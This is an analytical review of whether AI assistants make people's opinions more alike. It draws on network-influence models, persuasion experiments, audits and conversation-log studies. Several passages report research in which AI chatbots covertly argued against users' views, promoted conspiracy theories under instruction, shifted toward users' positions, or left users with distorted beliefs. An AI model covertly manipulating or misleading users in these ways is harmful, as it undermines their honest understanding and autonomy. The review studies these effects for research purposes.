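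### Agreement without common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Front-page news and market prices come close to this. If an assistant gives a million people the same answer in private, that answer is far from common knowledge even if they all believe it, because none of them can see what the others were told.

The difference matters when people want to act in line with others. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, model a large group of people who each want to choose an action close to the true value of some quantity and also close to what everyone else chooses. Each person has a private signal of the quantity, with independent errors, and they all see one public signal. Let p be the precision of the public signal, q the precision of each private one, and r, between 0 and 1, the importance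 of matching others. In equilibrium, people give the public signal a weight of

p / (p + q(1 − r))

Someone who cared only about accuracy would give the public signal a weight of p / (p + q). If the two signals are equally precise and r is 0.5, the weight is two-thirds instead of one-half. The extra weight is rational because a public signal helps people predict what others will do as well as what is true. But the extra weight also increases the effect that an error in the public signal has on everyone's actions.

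Suppose café owners want to raise their prices in line with their costs without straying far from their rivals. Each owner's estimate of the rise in costs is typically off by 2 percentage points, and so is a forecast that they have all seen. If a newspaper published the forecast and r is 0.5, they give it a weight of two-thirds. If the forecast is 3 points too high, their average price rise will be about 2 points too high.

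Now suppose each owner gets the same forecast privately from an assistant and assumes rivals have independent sources. The forecast no longer helps predict what rivals will do, so each owner gives it a weight of one-half. The average price rise is only 1.5 points too high. The price rises also differ more, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point instead of 0.67. But the owners' beliefs about costs are the same in both cases, because the forecast contains the same information.

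A private source can therefore make people's beliefs as alike as a public one without making their behaviour as alike. In this example the owners do slightly better with a private source, because their prices are closer on average to their true costs. They benefit only if they don't realise that they share a source. If they learn that every café in town uses the same assistant, its forecast will work like a public signal. They may also choose the same assistant deliberately, since Hellwig and Veldkamp's *Knowing What Others Know* shows that people who want to act alike also want to have the same information.

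In other situations, people lose something by not knowing that they agree. Suppose an assistant correctly persuades 100 tenants in a building that a rent increase is unlawful, and each would refuse to pay it if they expected at least half of the others to refuse. A notice in the lobby could start a rent strike. After 100 private conversations, every tenant may pay because each expects to be the only one refusing. Anyone who inferred the tenants' beliefs from their payments would conclude that the assistant had not influenced them.

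This kind of ignorance probably doesn't last on subjects that people discuss often, because people learn what others think from conversations and polls. It is more likely to persist on subjects that people find embarrassing or risky to raise, which they may also prefer to ask an assistant about.

### Who could notice the influence

An assistant's users can't observe its influence the way traders can observe a price. Someone asking a question for the first time doesn't even have an earlier answer to compare with the new one.

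One might reply that markets are opaque too, since traders have private information, many hide their identities, and a price reveals only part of what they know. The market experiments in the 2013 version of Enke and Zimmermann's paper support this reply. Groups of four buyers and four sellers traded an asset after seeing either overlapping or independent reports of its value. With overlapping reports, prices were too high when the shared estimate was high and too low when it was low. This happened even though the traders could see every price, knew that their reports overlapped, and learned the true value after each round.

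Visible prices therefore don't guarantee that anyone will discover or correct a shared mistake, but they let journalists and regulators see when something has changed without an obvious cause. An assistant's influence may leave no visible sign unless somebody measures it.

Polls are a poor substitute if they report only averages. An assistant that moved half the population up by 10 points and the other half down by 10 would leave the average unchanged. Chitiva and Hernández (2026), in *Platform-Induced Coordination*, prove a related result for a platform that chooses which posts each user sees. In their model, users' total response depends on how many people see each post but not on which people see it. Many targeting patterns therefore produce the same total, even though individual users act differently under each. Someone who observed only the total could not tell which pattern the platform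 had used.

Experiments can detect influence that users don't notice. Chitiva and Hernández cite a 2023 field experiment in which Gauthier and co-authors found that X's feed algorithm promoted conservative content and made users' political opinions more conservative. The effect persisted after the algorithm was switched off.

Auditors can look for tailoring by asking an assistant the same question from many test accounts whose histories suggest different opinions. In the mirroring example, users at 20% and 80% got answers of 26% and 74%. Dividing the 48-point difference between the answers by the 60-point difference between the users gives a c of 0.8. Because an assistant's answers vary from one conversation to the next, small differences take many conversations to detect. If an assistant endorses a policy 60% of the time to one kind of account and 50% of the time to another, an auditor needs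 nearly 400 conversations with each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

An audit can also compare different assistants. If three assistants were each right 70% of the time and erred independently, one would disagree with the other two on 63% of yes-or-no questions. Much less disagreement might mean that the questions were easy or that the assistants make the same errors. Sasahara and colleagues propose calculating how often independent advisers would disagree, adjusting for question difficulty and differences in accuracy. They call any remaining shortfall in disagreement a "dissent deficit" and treat it as evidence that the advisers are not independent.

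Test accounts have invented histories, so an assistant that remembers months of conversation may treat real users differently. Conversation logs that users choose to share would avoid this problem. They could show whether people with different views get different answers, and whether friends who agree had all received the same answer. But people who share their logs may not be typical, and the logs don't record what users believed before or after the conversation. To measure c from logs, researchers would need to ask users their opinions before they consult the assistant.

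A company could make its answers easier to check by publishing what its assistant tells people about common questions and how much the answers vary between users. Fay would then know that Gil's agreement might have come from the same answer, and critics could challenge a mistake without discovering it first. But publication would turn a private signal into a public one. By Morris and Shin's argument, people who want to act as others do would give the assistant's answers more weight than their accuracy justifies.

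## Experiments on how much people defer to a central source or an AI

In the numerical examples so far, the assistant has mostly had 5% or 10% of the social influence on a person, figures chosen for convenience. Experiments can suggest more realistic ones. In some, researchers put one person at the centre of a group and measured how far the others followed. In more recent experiments, people talked to an AI that tried to change their minds.

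### One person at the centre of a group

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, placed 1,040 people in networks of 40 and asked them to estimate quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. Everyone first answered alone, then twice saw the average of their contacts' answers and could revise their own. More accurate answers earned more money.

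In half of the 26 networks, everyone had four contacts. In the other half, one randomly chosen person was connected to all 39 others, who were not connected to each other. The person at the centre saw the average of the others' answers, and the others saw only the centre's answer. The screens looked the same in both kinds of network, so those 39 people could not tell that they were all seeing the same number. In that respect they resembled users who consult the same assistant privately. Eight control groups revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

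In the decentralised networks, the standard deviation of the answers fell from 0.96 to 0.55, in units of the standard deviation of the first answers to each question. It also fell significantly in the centralised networks, but barely changed in the control groups, from 0.97 to 0.95. People's answers therefore became more alike in networks with or without a hub, as they do in the DeGroot model.

The hub mattered more for accuracy. The table shows the error of each group's average answer, in the same units.

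| Type of group | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Decentralised | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Centralised, centre's answer on the true side of the group's average | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Centralised, centre's answer on the other side | 0.84 | 1.01 |

The central person's answer moved the group towards the truth in 30 of 57 cases and away from it in 27. People who were accurate on one question were hardly more likely than others to be accurate on another, so the group couldn't have fixed this by choosing a central person with a good record. An AI assistant probably knows more than a random member of the public, and would move people towards the truth more often. But the experiment supports Golub and Jackson's point that a group with a central source takes on a large part of that source's error.

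The simplest DeGroot model doesn't predict the improvement in the decentralised groups. In that model, if everyone has the same number of contacts and gives them the same weight, the group's average never changes. In the experiment, the average moved towards the truth because people whose first answers were worse tended to revise them more. If people also defer to an assistant mostly on subjects they know little about, deference will do less damage than a model with one fixed β predicts.

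Becker and colleagues also measured how much weight people gave to others' answers. At each revision, more than 80% of people gave a new answer between their old one and the average they saw. These people gave that average a weight of 37% at the first revision and 26% at the second. The figures pool both kinds of network, but they suggest that people at the edge of a centralised network gave a stranger's guess roughly a third of the weight.

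The fall from 37% to 26% suggests that people stayed partly attached to their original answers. In the DeGroot model, they would have covered the same share of the remaining distance both times. If all the weight they kept had instead gone to their original answer, they would hardly have moved the second time, because their first revision would already have balanced that answer against the average. The actual behaviour lies between these two cases. If the average they saw stayed roughly where it was and kept its weight of 37%, the figures fit a λ of about 0.2. This is a rough calculation, and a twelve-minute experiment on guessing about sweets can't show how attached people are to their views on abortion.

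Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, explain why a hub sometimes helps even without special knowledge. They reanalysed four experiments in which 2,885 people made 15,562 estimates. On many questions, most people guess low and a few guess far too high. Suppose a jar holds 500 sweets, nine people guess 500 and a tenth guesses 10,500. The average is 1,500. If one randomly chosen person gets a third of the influence and the rest is shared equally among all ten, there is a 90% chance that this person is one of the nine, in which case the group's estimate falls to about 1,170.

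In the remaining 10% of cases, the estimate rises to 4,500. The hub therefore makes the group more accurate nine times out of ten, although in this example the average error is 1,000 with or without the hub. In real data, groups with more centralised influence made smaller errors when a distribution with a long upper tail fitted the first answers better than a bell curve, which was the more common case, and larger errors when the bell curve fitted better.

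The analysis treated any group discussion as a move towards centralised influence, because some members always end up having more influence than others, so it isn't a clean test of one dominant source. It also measured error, not the final spread of opinions. The advantage of centralised influence depends on a few enormous guesses. A probability can't exceed 100%, so a hub has less scope to help in this way when people are judging how likely something is.

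### Whether people average or reason

*Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, by Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri, reports experiments on how many people follow the majority of their contacts, which is the DeGroot rule for yes-or-no guesses, and how many use Bayes' rule to work out what their contacts' guesses reveal. Participants in networks of seven each received a clue about which of two possibilities was true. They then guessed repeatedly, seeing their contacts' previous guesses each time.

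They estimated that 10% of the 665 participants from Indian villages were Bayesian, compared with 50% of the 350 students at a university in Mexico City. The standard errors are large, at 13 and 18 percentage points, but particular patterns of behaviour also differed between the two samples:

| Behaviour that Bayesian reasoning would rule out | Villagers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Staying with a wrong guess because a close-knit group agreed on it | 94.6% | 30.3% |
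| Failing to copy a contact who could see everything they saw and more | 82.9% | 54.5% |
| Reacting to contacts' new guesses after learning what the majority of the original clues said | 94.5% | 60.0% |

Each percentage is the share of occasions on which people made the mistake, out of those on which it was possible. The first two count as mistakes only if everyone else reasons well too. The third is a form of double counting, like the correlation neglect described in the section on private conversations. The better-informed contact in the second row is a small hub, and most villagers gave it too little weight. People who average naively can therefore count some information several times and still defer too little to the best-informed source. If they treat an assistant the same way, β may be too low on questions the assistant answers well.

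The first row also suggests a limit on homogenisation. Chandrasekhar and colleagues call a group a clan if each member has more links inside it than outside. Once a clan of majority-followers agrees on an answer, its members never change their minds, whatever the rest of the network believes. In the DeGroot model, such a group would drift slowly towards everyone else, because its members pass on small changes of opinion, which people who exchange only yes-or-no answers cannot do. A clan can therefore keep its answer when an assistant that disagrees counts as just one more contact, but not when its members trust the assistant more than each other.

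### How far an AI can move opinions

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically took 14 minutes. The table shows how far participants moved towards the policy, compared with people who chatted to an AI about something non-political.

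| Who argued for the policy | Average movement |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| Debaters from the same group after coaching based on the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI models | 13.9 points |

Much of the AI models' advantage came from speed. They wrote 294-word replies almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the debaters' pace and length, claims fell to about 12 per conversation and the models did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI, so the result concerns the effect of a large volume of argument and doesn't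 show that people trust AI more than they trust other people.

People's beliefs about an AI can also affect how much it persuades them. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which an AI model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they thought an AI could not be persuaded and saw little point in trying. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a simple label had little effect, but a card that disclosed the chatbot's persuasive intent and showed its exact instructions reduced persuasion on all 60 policy issues tested, by an estimated 2 points or more on each.

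How much an AI persuades people also depends on the model and the subject. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. Taken together, the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. When the subject was a US presidential candidate rather than a policy, a conversation of about six minutes moved support by nearly 4 points out of 100, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. But conversation may not always make an AI much more persuasive. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailoring a message to its reader nor letting the reader discuss it with the AI persuaded people much more than one generic message.

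In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The AI could substantially raise or lower their belief, depending on its instructions. Telling it to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. A later correction also reversed the rise in belief, so the effect of one source depends on whether people hear from another.

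These effects fade over several months. Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 of their participants rate the same policies again five to ten months later. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment, the AI raised donations to a charity by 21 pence out of each £1 bonus, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers. Four and a half months later, the researchers could not detect either effect on a new donation.

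Hackenburg and colleagues report average movements, not changes in the spread of opinions, but some of their results suggest that the spread fell. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly hostile to the policy and 3.7 among those who started out fairly favourable. Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI. If the least favourable people move furthest, opinions come closer together. Averaging models also predict this, because people far from a source's opinion have further to move. Some of the difference may arise because the scale has a maximum, since someone who starts at 90 can't rise by 13.9 points.

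### When people are not there to be persuaded

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in a setting closer to everyday use than a conversation devoted to arguing about policy. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups had an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

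Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument.

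The chatbot argued against whatever each user believed, so it pushed supporters and opponents towards each other. If the population were split into two equal camps, each one standard deviation from the average opinion, the covert chatbot would narrow the gap between them by about 3%, and the open conversation would narrow it by 36%. Neither would change the average.

The experiment is strong evidence about hidden persuasion on a subject people already have views on, but weaker evidence about whether ordinary assistants make people's views more alike. Its comparison group also used a chatbot, so any such effect from an unmodified chatbot's normal answers would have occurred in both groups, and the comparison would not reveal it. People may also defer to an assistant far more on a question they have never considered than on one where it contradicts them.

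Two other experiments looked at advice instead of political argument. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with an AI, another person or nobody. They rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups. Hackenburg and colleagues had instructed their AI to raise donations using a particular strategy, which may explain why their experiment found a large effect and Cheung's didn't. Either way, asking people how convincing they find an assistant is a poor way to measure β.

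Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans for *What Would Jeeves Do?* and randomly chose some of them to talk to an AI about inflation for up to five minutes. The AI generally recommended spending less. The conversation changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their uncertainty and their explanations of inflation largely unchanged. An assistant might therefore make people's behaviour more alike without making their beliefs more alike, an effect that opinion-dynamics models would not capture if they track only beliefs.

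### When the AI gives way

In the experiments so far, people could move towards the AI's position. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also measured how far the AI moved towards theirs. Each of the 266 participants considered one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should require community service. Two groups debated their topics for at least ten minutes with a version of GPT-4o that began by taking the opposite side. In one of these groups, the model also had information about the participant's background and views. A control group read an opposing statement and could search the web.

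On a five-point scale, the opinions of people who debated the standard chatbot changed by an average of 0.12 points more than those of the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The chatbot's own position changed by 1.20 points. The gap between person and chatbot shrank from 3.46 points to 1.71. When the chatbot had personal information, it moved slightly more, by 1.46 points. Participants noticed that the gap had narrowed but underestimated by how much.

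The experiment's design makes the result for people less decisive. Members of the control group also read an argument against their view, and their opinions changed by an average of 0.75 points, so the experiment compares a debate with a written argument rather than with no argument. The measure counts a one-point move towards the chatbot the same as a one-point move away. It also can't show whether participants' opinions became more alike, because it tracks the gap between each person and their own chatbot. Jiang and colleagues measured opinions only at the end of the session.

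The result for the chatbot matters more for the models. Treating an assistant as a stubborn node seemed a fair approximation over weeks, but this chatbot moved about a third of the way toward the user's position within a single conversation, even though its designers had told it to take the other side. Each user left with a different final answer, depending on what they had argued. An assistant like this acts less like a single hub than like the mirroring assistant of the previous section, which keeps most of the differences between users.

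Mirroring could still push people towards extremes if, as in the earlier example, they treat an agreeable answer as new evidence. The closest experimental test is *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, in which 1,968 people discussed issues such as housing and immigration with an AI that tried either to strengthen or to weaken their views. Trying to weaken people's views reduced their confidence for up to 21 days, but trying to strengthen them did not increase it.

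This is reassuring about extremity, although one conversation with an AI that sets out to strengthen someone's view differs from a year of daily agreement. The lasting loss of confidence may matter more for homogenisation. If people who are less sure of their views also hold them less firmly, their λ falls, and both the assistant and their neighbours influence them more. The link between confidence and λ is a guess, because the study didn't measure the weights people later gave to others.

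A chatbot can also temporarily bring opposing groups closer together. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people talked to a chatbot that represented their own political side or the other and either agreed or disagreed with them. One conversation produced changes, but they had disappeared by a follow-up more than two weeks later.

### Rough values of reliance

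None of these experiments measured β directly. A rough value for the weight people gave the AI is the distance they moved divided by the distance between their starting view and the view the AI argued for. The results by Velez and colleagues are easy to convert. On a yes-or-no question, a person's own answer and the opposite one are 100 points apart, so a movement of 1 point is a weight of 0.01 and a movement of 21 points is a weight of 0.21. (The figures in standard deviations give about 0.02 and 0.18 if the population consists of two equal camps.)

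The 13.9-point movement that Hackenburg and colleagues found corresponds to a weight of 0.28 if people started at 50 on average and the AI argued for full agreement, at 100. If people had started at 60, the weight would be 0.35.

The table applies these weights to the two towns from the Friedkin-Johnsen example, which start 60 points apart and use an assistant that always answers 50%. Attachment (λ) is 0.3, which leaves 0.7 for social influence, and β is each weight divided by 0.7. These figures are illustrations, not estimates by either research team.

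| Result | Weight on the assistant | Reliance (β) | Final gap between the towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.01 | 0.01 | 58 points |
| One open conversation about a UK policy, five to ten months later | 0.04 | 0.05 | 53 points |
| One open conversation after eight weeks with an unmodified chatbot | 0.21 | 0.30 | 35 points |
| One open conversation about a UK policy, immediately afterwards | 0.28 | 0.40 | 31 points |

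The two open conversations give fairly similar values, considering that they covered different subjects in different countries. The lowest and highest values differ by a factor of 28. With the lowest, the assistant hardly affects the gap, and with the highest it removes almost half of it. Putting these values into the models therefore doesn't settle whether homogenisation would be large or small, at least until we know which situation everyday use resembles.

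Unlike the high figures, the low one also depends on how often users heard the chatbot's arguments, because in the covert experiment the chatbot could argue only when the user raised the topic. If most users seldom did, a weight of 0.01 could mean that they resisted the arguments or that they rarely heard them. The models don't distinguish between these explanations, because they assume that everyone consults the assistant about the same question in every round.

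How often that happens matters a lot because the effects fade. Suppose each open conversation moves a person 26% of the remaining distance towards the AI's view (12.9 points from a starting point of 50). Suppose also that the movement then fades by a constant proportion each month, from 12.9 points to 1.9 over ten months, so that half of it is gone after about 3.6 months. Someone who has the same conversation once a year will be only 3% of the way towards the AI's view just before the next one. Someone who has it every month will settle at 55% of the way just before each conversation and 67% just after.

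This calculation assumes that the twentieth conversation is as persuasive as the first, which nobody has shown. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research. People may run out of new arguments to hear, or learn to ignore a chatbot that keeps repeating the same point. But the example shows why a small effect after ten months doesn't rule out a large effect on people who keep asking.

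### Why effects on individuals do not simply add up

Even if one conversation moves a person by 14 points, a billion people using assistants would not necessarily move public opinion by 14 points. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Experiments like Hackenburg and colleagues' guarantee the first step by paying people to take part.

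If one adult in 20 discussed a particular policy with an assistant in a given month and moved by 13.9 points, the average across all adults would rise by only 0.7 points. Ten months later, that rise would have faded to about 0.1 points. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news even as AI spreads, which would keep the share who consult an assistant about politics small. The share may be much larger for medical symptoms or recipes, where people do look for answers.

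People who change their minds also influence others, but most experiments treat each participant separately, so they don't count anyone a participant later persuades. In the two-town example, the assistant had a direct weight of 0.07, so in an experiment on one resident, that person would move 7% of the way to the assistant's answer. But the town's average ended up 19% of the way there, because the residents also influenced one another.

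Costello and colleagues asked participants to write mock social media posts. Those whom the AI had argued out of a conspiracy theory wrote noticeably more accurate posts, while those whom it had argued into one wrote much the same as before. Corrections might therefore spread further than false beliefs, even if both have a similar effect on the person who talked to the AI.

The effect on a population also depends on what the AI replaces. Someone who talks to an assistant about immigration might otherwise have talked to a canvasser, read a newspaper or not thought about it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that almost nothing is known about how often AI persuasion displaces other kinds of persuasion. If it replaced many human persuaders who argued for different policies, people's beliefs could become more alike even if no individual's views shifted more than before.

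Opposing effects can cancel out too. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not appeared outside them. We would expect no shift in average opinion if assistants pushed people in different directions, but also if they pushed everyone towards the middle. For example, if the two camps were equal in size, the covert chatbot's arguments would have left the average unchanged however persuasive they were.

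The average change in opinion also doesn't show whether people's opinions became more alike. For example, two people might start at 20 and 80, and an AI might raise their opinions by an average of 10 points. The gap between them stays at 60 points if both move equally, shrinks to 40 if only the first moves, and grows to 80 if only the second does.

Researchers could often use existing data to test whether talking to an AI makes people's opinions more alike. They already have each participant's opinion before and after the experiment, so they could compare the change in the standard deviation among people who talked to the AI with the change in the control group. Hackenburg and colleagues have published the data behind their results. To capture what happens when people also talk to one another, researchers would need to randomise whole communities instead of individuals. Some towns or workplaces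 would get one shared assistant, others a mixture of assistants that give different answers, and others none. The researchers would measure the spread of opinions in each over several months.

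## Evidence from assistants in use

Until someone runs such an experiment, evidence about everyday use has to come from records that people leave for other reasons, such as conversation logs, published writing and stock trades.

### Topics in a year of ChatGPT conversations

Besides building their model of lock-in, Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 over about a year. These people used the models through a mirror site rather than through ChatGPT itself. If feedback between users and an assistant narrows people's ideas, the topics in users' messages should become less diverse over time. The decline should also steepen whenever a version trained on newer human data replaces an older one.

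A language model extracted about 5.4 million concepts, such as "climate change" or "world cup", from the conversations. A clustering program then arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad categories nearer the root. Most of the analysis covers the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion, which the researchers call "value-laden".

Their main measure, lineage diversity, starts with two concepts picked at random from users' messages and finds the smallest branch that contains both. If the tree has T concepts and the branch has B, then

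lineage diversity = 1 − log(average of T/B) / log T

The result is 1 if every pair meets only at the root, and 0 if every concept is the same. In a tree of a million concepts, it is 0.5 if every pair meets in a branch of 1,000.

Because the formula averages T/B, a few identical pairs affect the result greatly. Suppose one concept in a tree of a million makes up 1% of all mentions and the others are completely unrelated. Lineage diversity is then 0.67. If an election raises that concept's share to 10%, lineage diversity falls to 0.33, although the other 90% of mentions are as varied as before. A big news story could therefore look like a sharp loss of variety.

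Over the year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell in GPT-4 users' messages and rose in GPT-3.5-turbo users' messages, and both trends were statistically significant. Users may have moved some kinds of tasks from one model to the other, but Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains such a large difference on value-laden topics. The GPT-3.5-turbo trend also depends on how they cleaned the data. Across all topics, diversity fell when they kept messages that looked automated and rose when they removed those messages.

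The evidence on version changes is more consistent. The researchers used a regression kink design, fitting one curve to diversity before each version change and another to diversity after it, then testing whether the slopes differed at the date of the change. Most other influences, such as growth in the number of users, change gradually and shouldn't alter the slope on that day. The trend in value-laden diversity turned downward at all three version changes for which they had data. With other measures of diversity, the result for the last GPT-3.5 update was mostly not significant, and with one measure it was in the opposite direction.

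To check that this wasn't due to a change in who was using the site, they also followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for each user's identity, language and other characteristics. In the main analysis, which covers 181 people, users' topics became less diverse after version changes. The p-value was 0.07, meaning that a result at least this strong would occur about 7% of the time if version changes had no effect. Diversity fell in all six variants of the analysis, but the drop was statistically significant in only two.

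Even a real bend in the trend would not show that feedback caused it. A new version may refuse more political questions or be better at programming. Either change could alter what people type from the first day and produce the same bend, even if the version had learned nothing from users. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred and call the evidence preliminary.

Among people who used the site only a little, those with more conversations covered a wider range of topics, while among heavy users, those with more conversations covered a narrower range. New users may discover more uses for an assistant as they go along. People who find it unhelpful also tend to leave, so those who stay are not a random sample.

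Topics are also a poor measure of beliefs. If half of all users ask why abortion should be legal and the other half ask why it should be banned, their messages share a topic but their opinions are opposite. A million people could also ask about a million different subjects and accept everything the assistant tells them. The spread of opinions that the models predict could therefore move in the opposite direction from lineage diversity.

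### Whether different assistants give the same answers

Competition between assistants preserves disagreement only if their answers differ. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 language models on 100 open-ended requests based on real WildChat messages, such as writing a motto or a product description. They sampled 50 answers per request from each model, then used a program that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers to measure how similar the answers were. On this measure, identical texts score 1, and answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

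Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Answers from a single model were more alike, with an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies in different countries, used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because any two sensible answers to one request share a subject and a style even if their ideas differ. They compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Answers from different models at the lower end of the range are about as similar as answers that express different ideas.

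Some similarity remains after this correction. The original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river, as did 90.2% of the responses they obtained from the original study. Two answers picked at random from the newer models would both mention a river about 65% of the time (0.805²).

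Neither team knows how often people would compare time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the metaphor is ancient. They tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that AI had written most of what they received. Without that comparison, the similarity of assistants' answers can't show that using assistants leaves people with fewer ideas than they would otherwise have had. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

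Users can get more varied answers by asking for them. With instructions to take an unusual approach, the share of classifiable answers expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The total number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and more answers were hard to classify. A company could add such instructions to its assistant, so the similarity isn't fixed by the technology.

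Burn-Murdoch's *Financial Times* analysis, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, found that all the most popular chatbots nudge people away from the most extreme political positions. It used tens of thousands of survey responses, which came from the Cooperative Election Study according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). Hvylya, a news site that summarised the results, reports that Grok guides conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek guide them towards the centre-left. A critique in UnHerd (2026) calls the analysis "at best, questionable". Even if the analysis is right about how chatbots steer conversations, it doesn't establish what users believe afterwards.

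Rival assistants that lean in different directions but stay near the centre would do little to preserve disagreement. In the two-town example from the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a shared assistant that answered 50% left the towns 48.6 points apart. If one town's assistant answered 45% and the other's answered 55%, the towns would end 50.5 points apart.

This calculation assumes that each town picks the assistant closer to its own view, and there is some evidence that people would. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,000 participants in which people preferred assistants that shared their opinions and considered them more trustworthy and persuasive. If companies competed for users by offering assistants with more distinct opinions, more disagreement would survive than in the calculation.

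### Whether people's words and ideas grow alike

Assistants seem to have changed how people talk. The review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites research showing that words ChatGPT favours became abruptly more common in spontaneous speech within two years of its release. The change in speech matters because an increase in writing could just mean that people were pasting in the assistant's text.

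Vocabulary is probably easier to change than opinion. Few people care which of two synonyms they use, so their attachment (λ) to a word is presumably close to zero, and the DeGroot model may describe its spread fairly well. People can also pick up a word from a colleague without using an assistant. People are likely to defend their views on immigration much harder, so a change in vocabulary shows that assistants can reach a whole population, but not how much they change its beliefs.

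The evidence on ideas comes mostly from controlled tasks. Qiu and colleagues cite several studies that found a loss of diversity across groups of people who used AI, including one on creative ideas. The experiments on AI-assisted writing described earlier also found that essays were more neutral and their writers seemed more alike. USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* summarises a review by psychologists and computer scientists who argue that assistants favour the values of Western, educated and wealthy people. They warn that this could standardise how people communicate and reason. Their review is an opinion piece that draws on other people's studies, so it supports the concern but does not measure the change.

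AI can make people's opinions look more alike than they are. On Habermolt, a platform in real use, people send AI representatives to deliberate for them. *Habermolt* (2026) reports that opinions the representatives wrote on their own had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions based on an interview with the user about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions written without an interview began with the same words.

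Representatives with longer user profiles did not write more distinctive opinions, although people with long profiles may have been more like one another. Personalisation therefore doesn't guarantee variety if the assistant has to guess what someone thinks about a new question. Similarly, the predictive platform described earlier assigned average opinions to people it couldn't observe. In Habermolt's case, though, the users' own beliefs may not have changed.

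### Real conversations that distort beliefs

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used AI models to rate each conversation, so that no person had to read it. One rating was for "reality distortion potential", the risk that a conversation would leave the user with false beliefs.

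This risk was severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include about 76,000 severe cases. In 0.048% of conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, for example by thanking Claude for opening their eyes to a conspiracy. The researchers consider this a lower bound, because users may act on a false belief without mentioning it.

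These figures are approximate. The AI ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a conversation rated severe might actually be moderate. The data come from one company's product, and the researchers couldn't follow a user from one conversation to the next.

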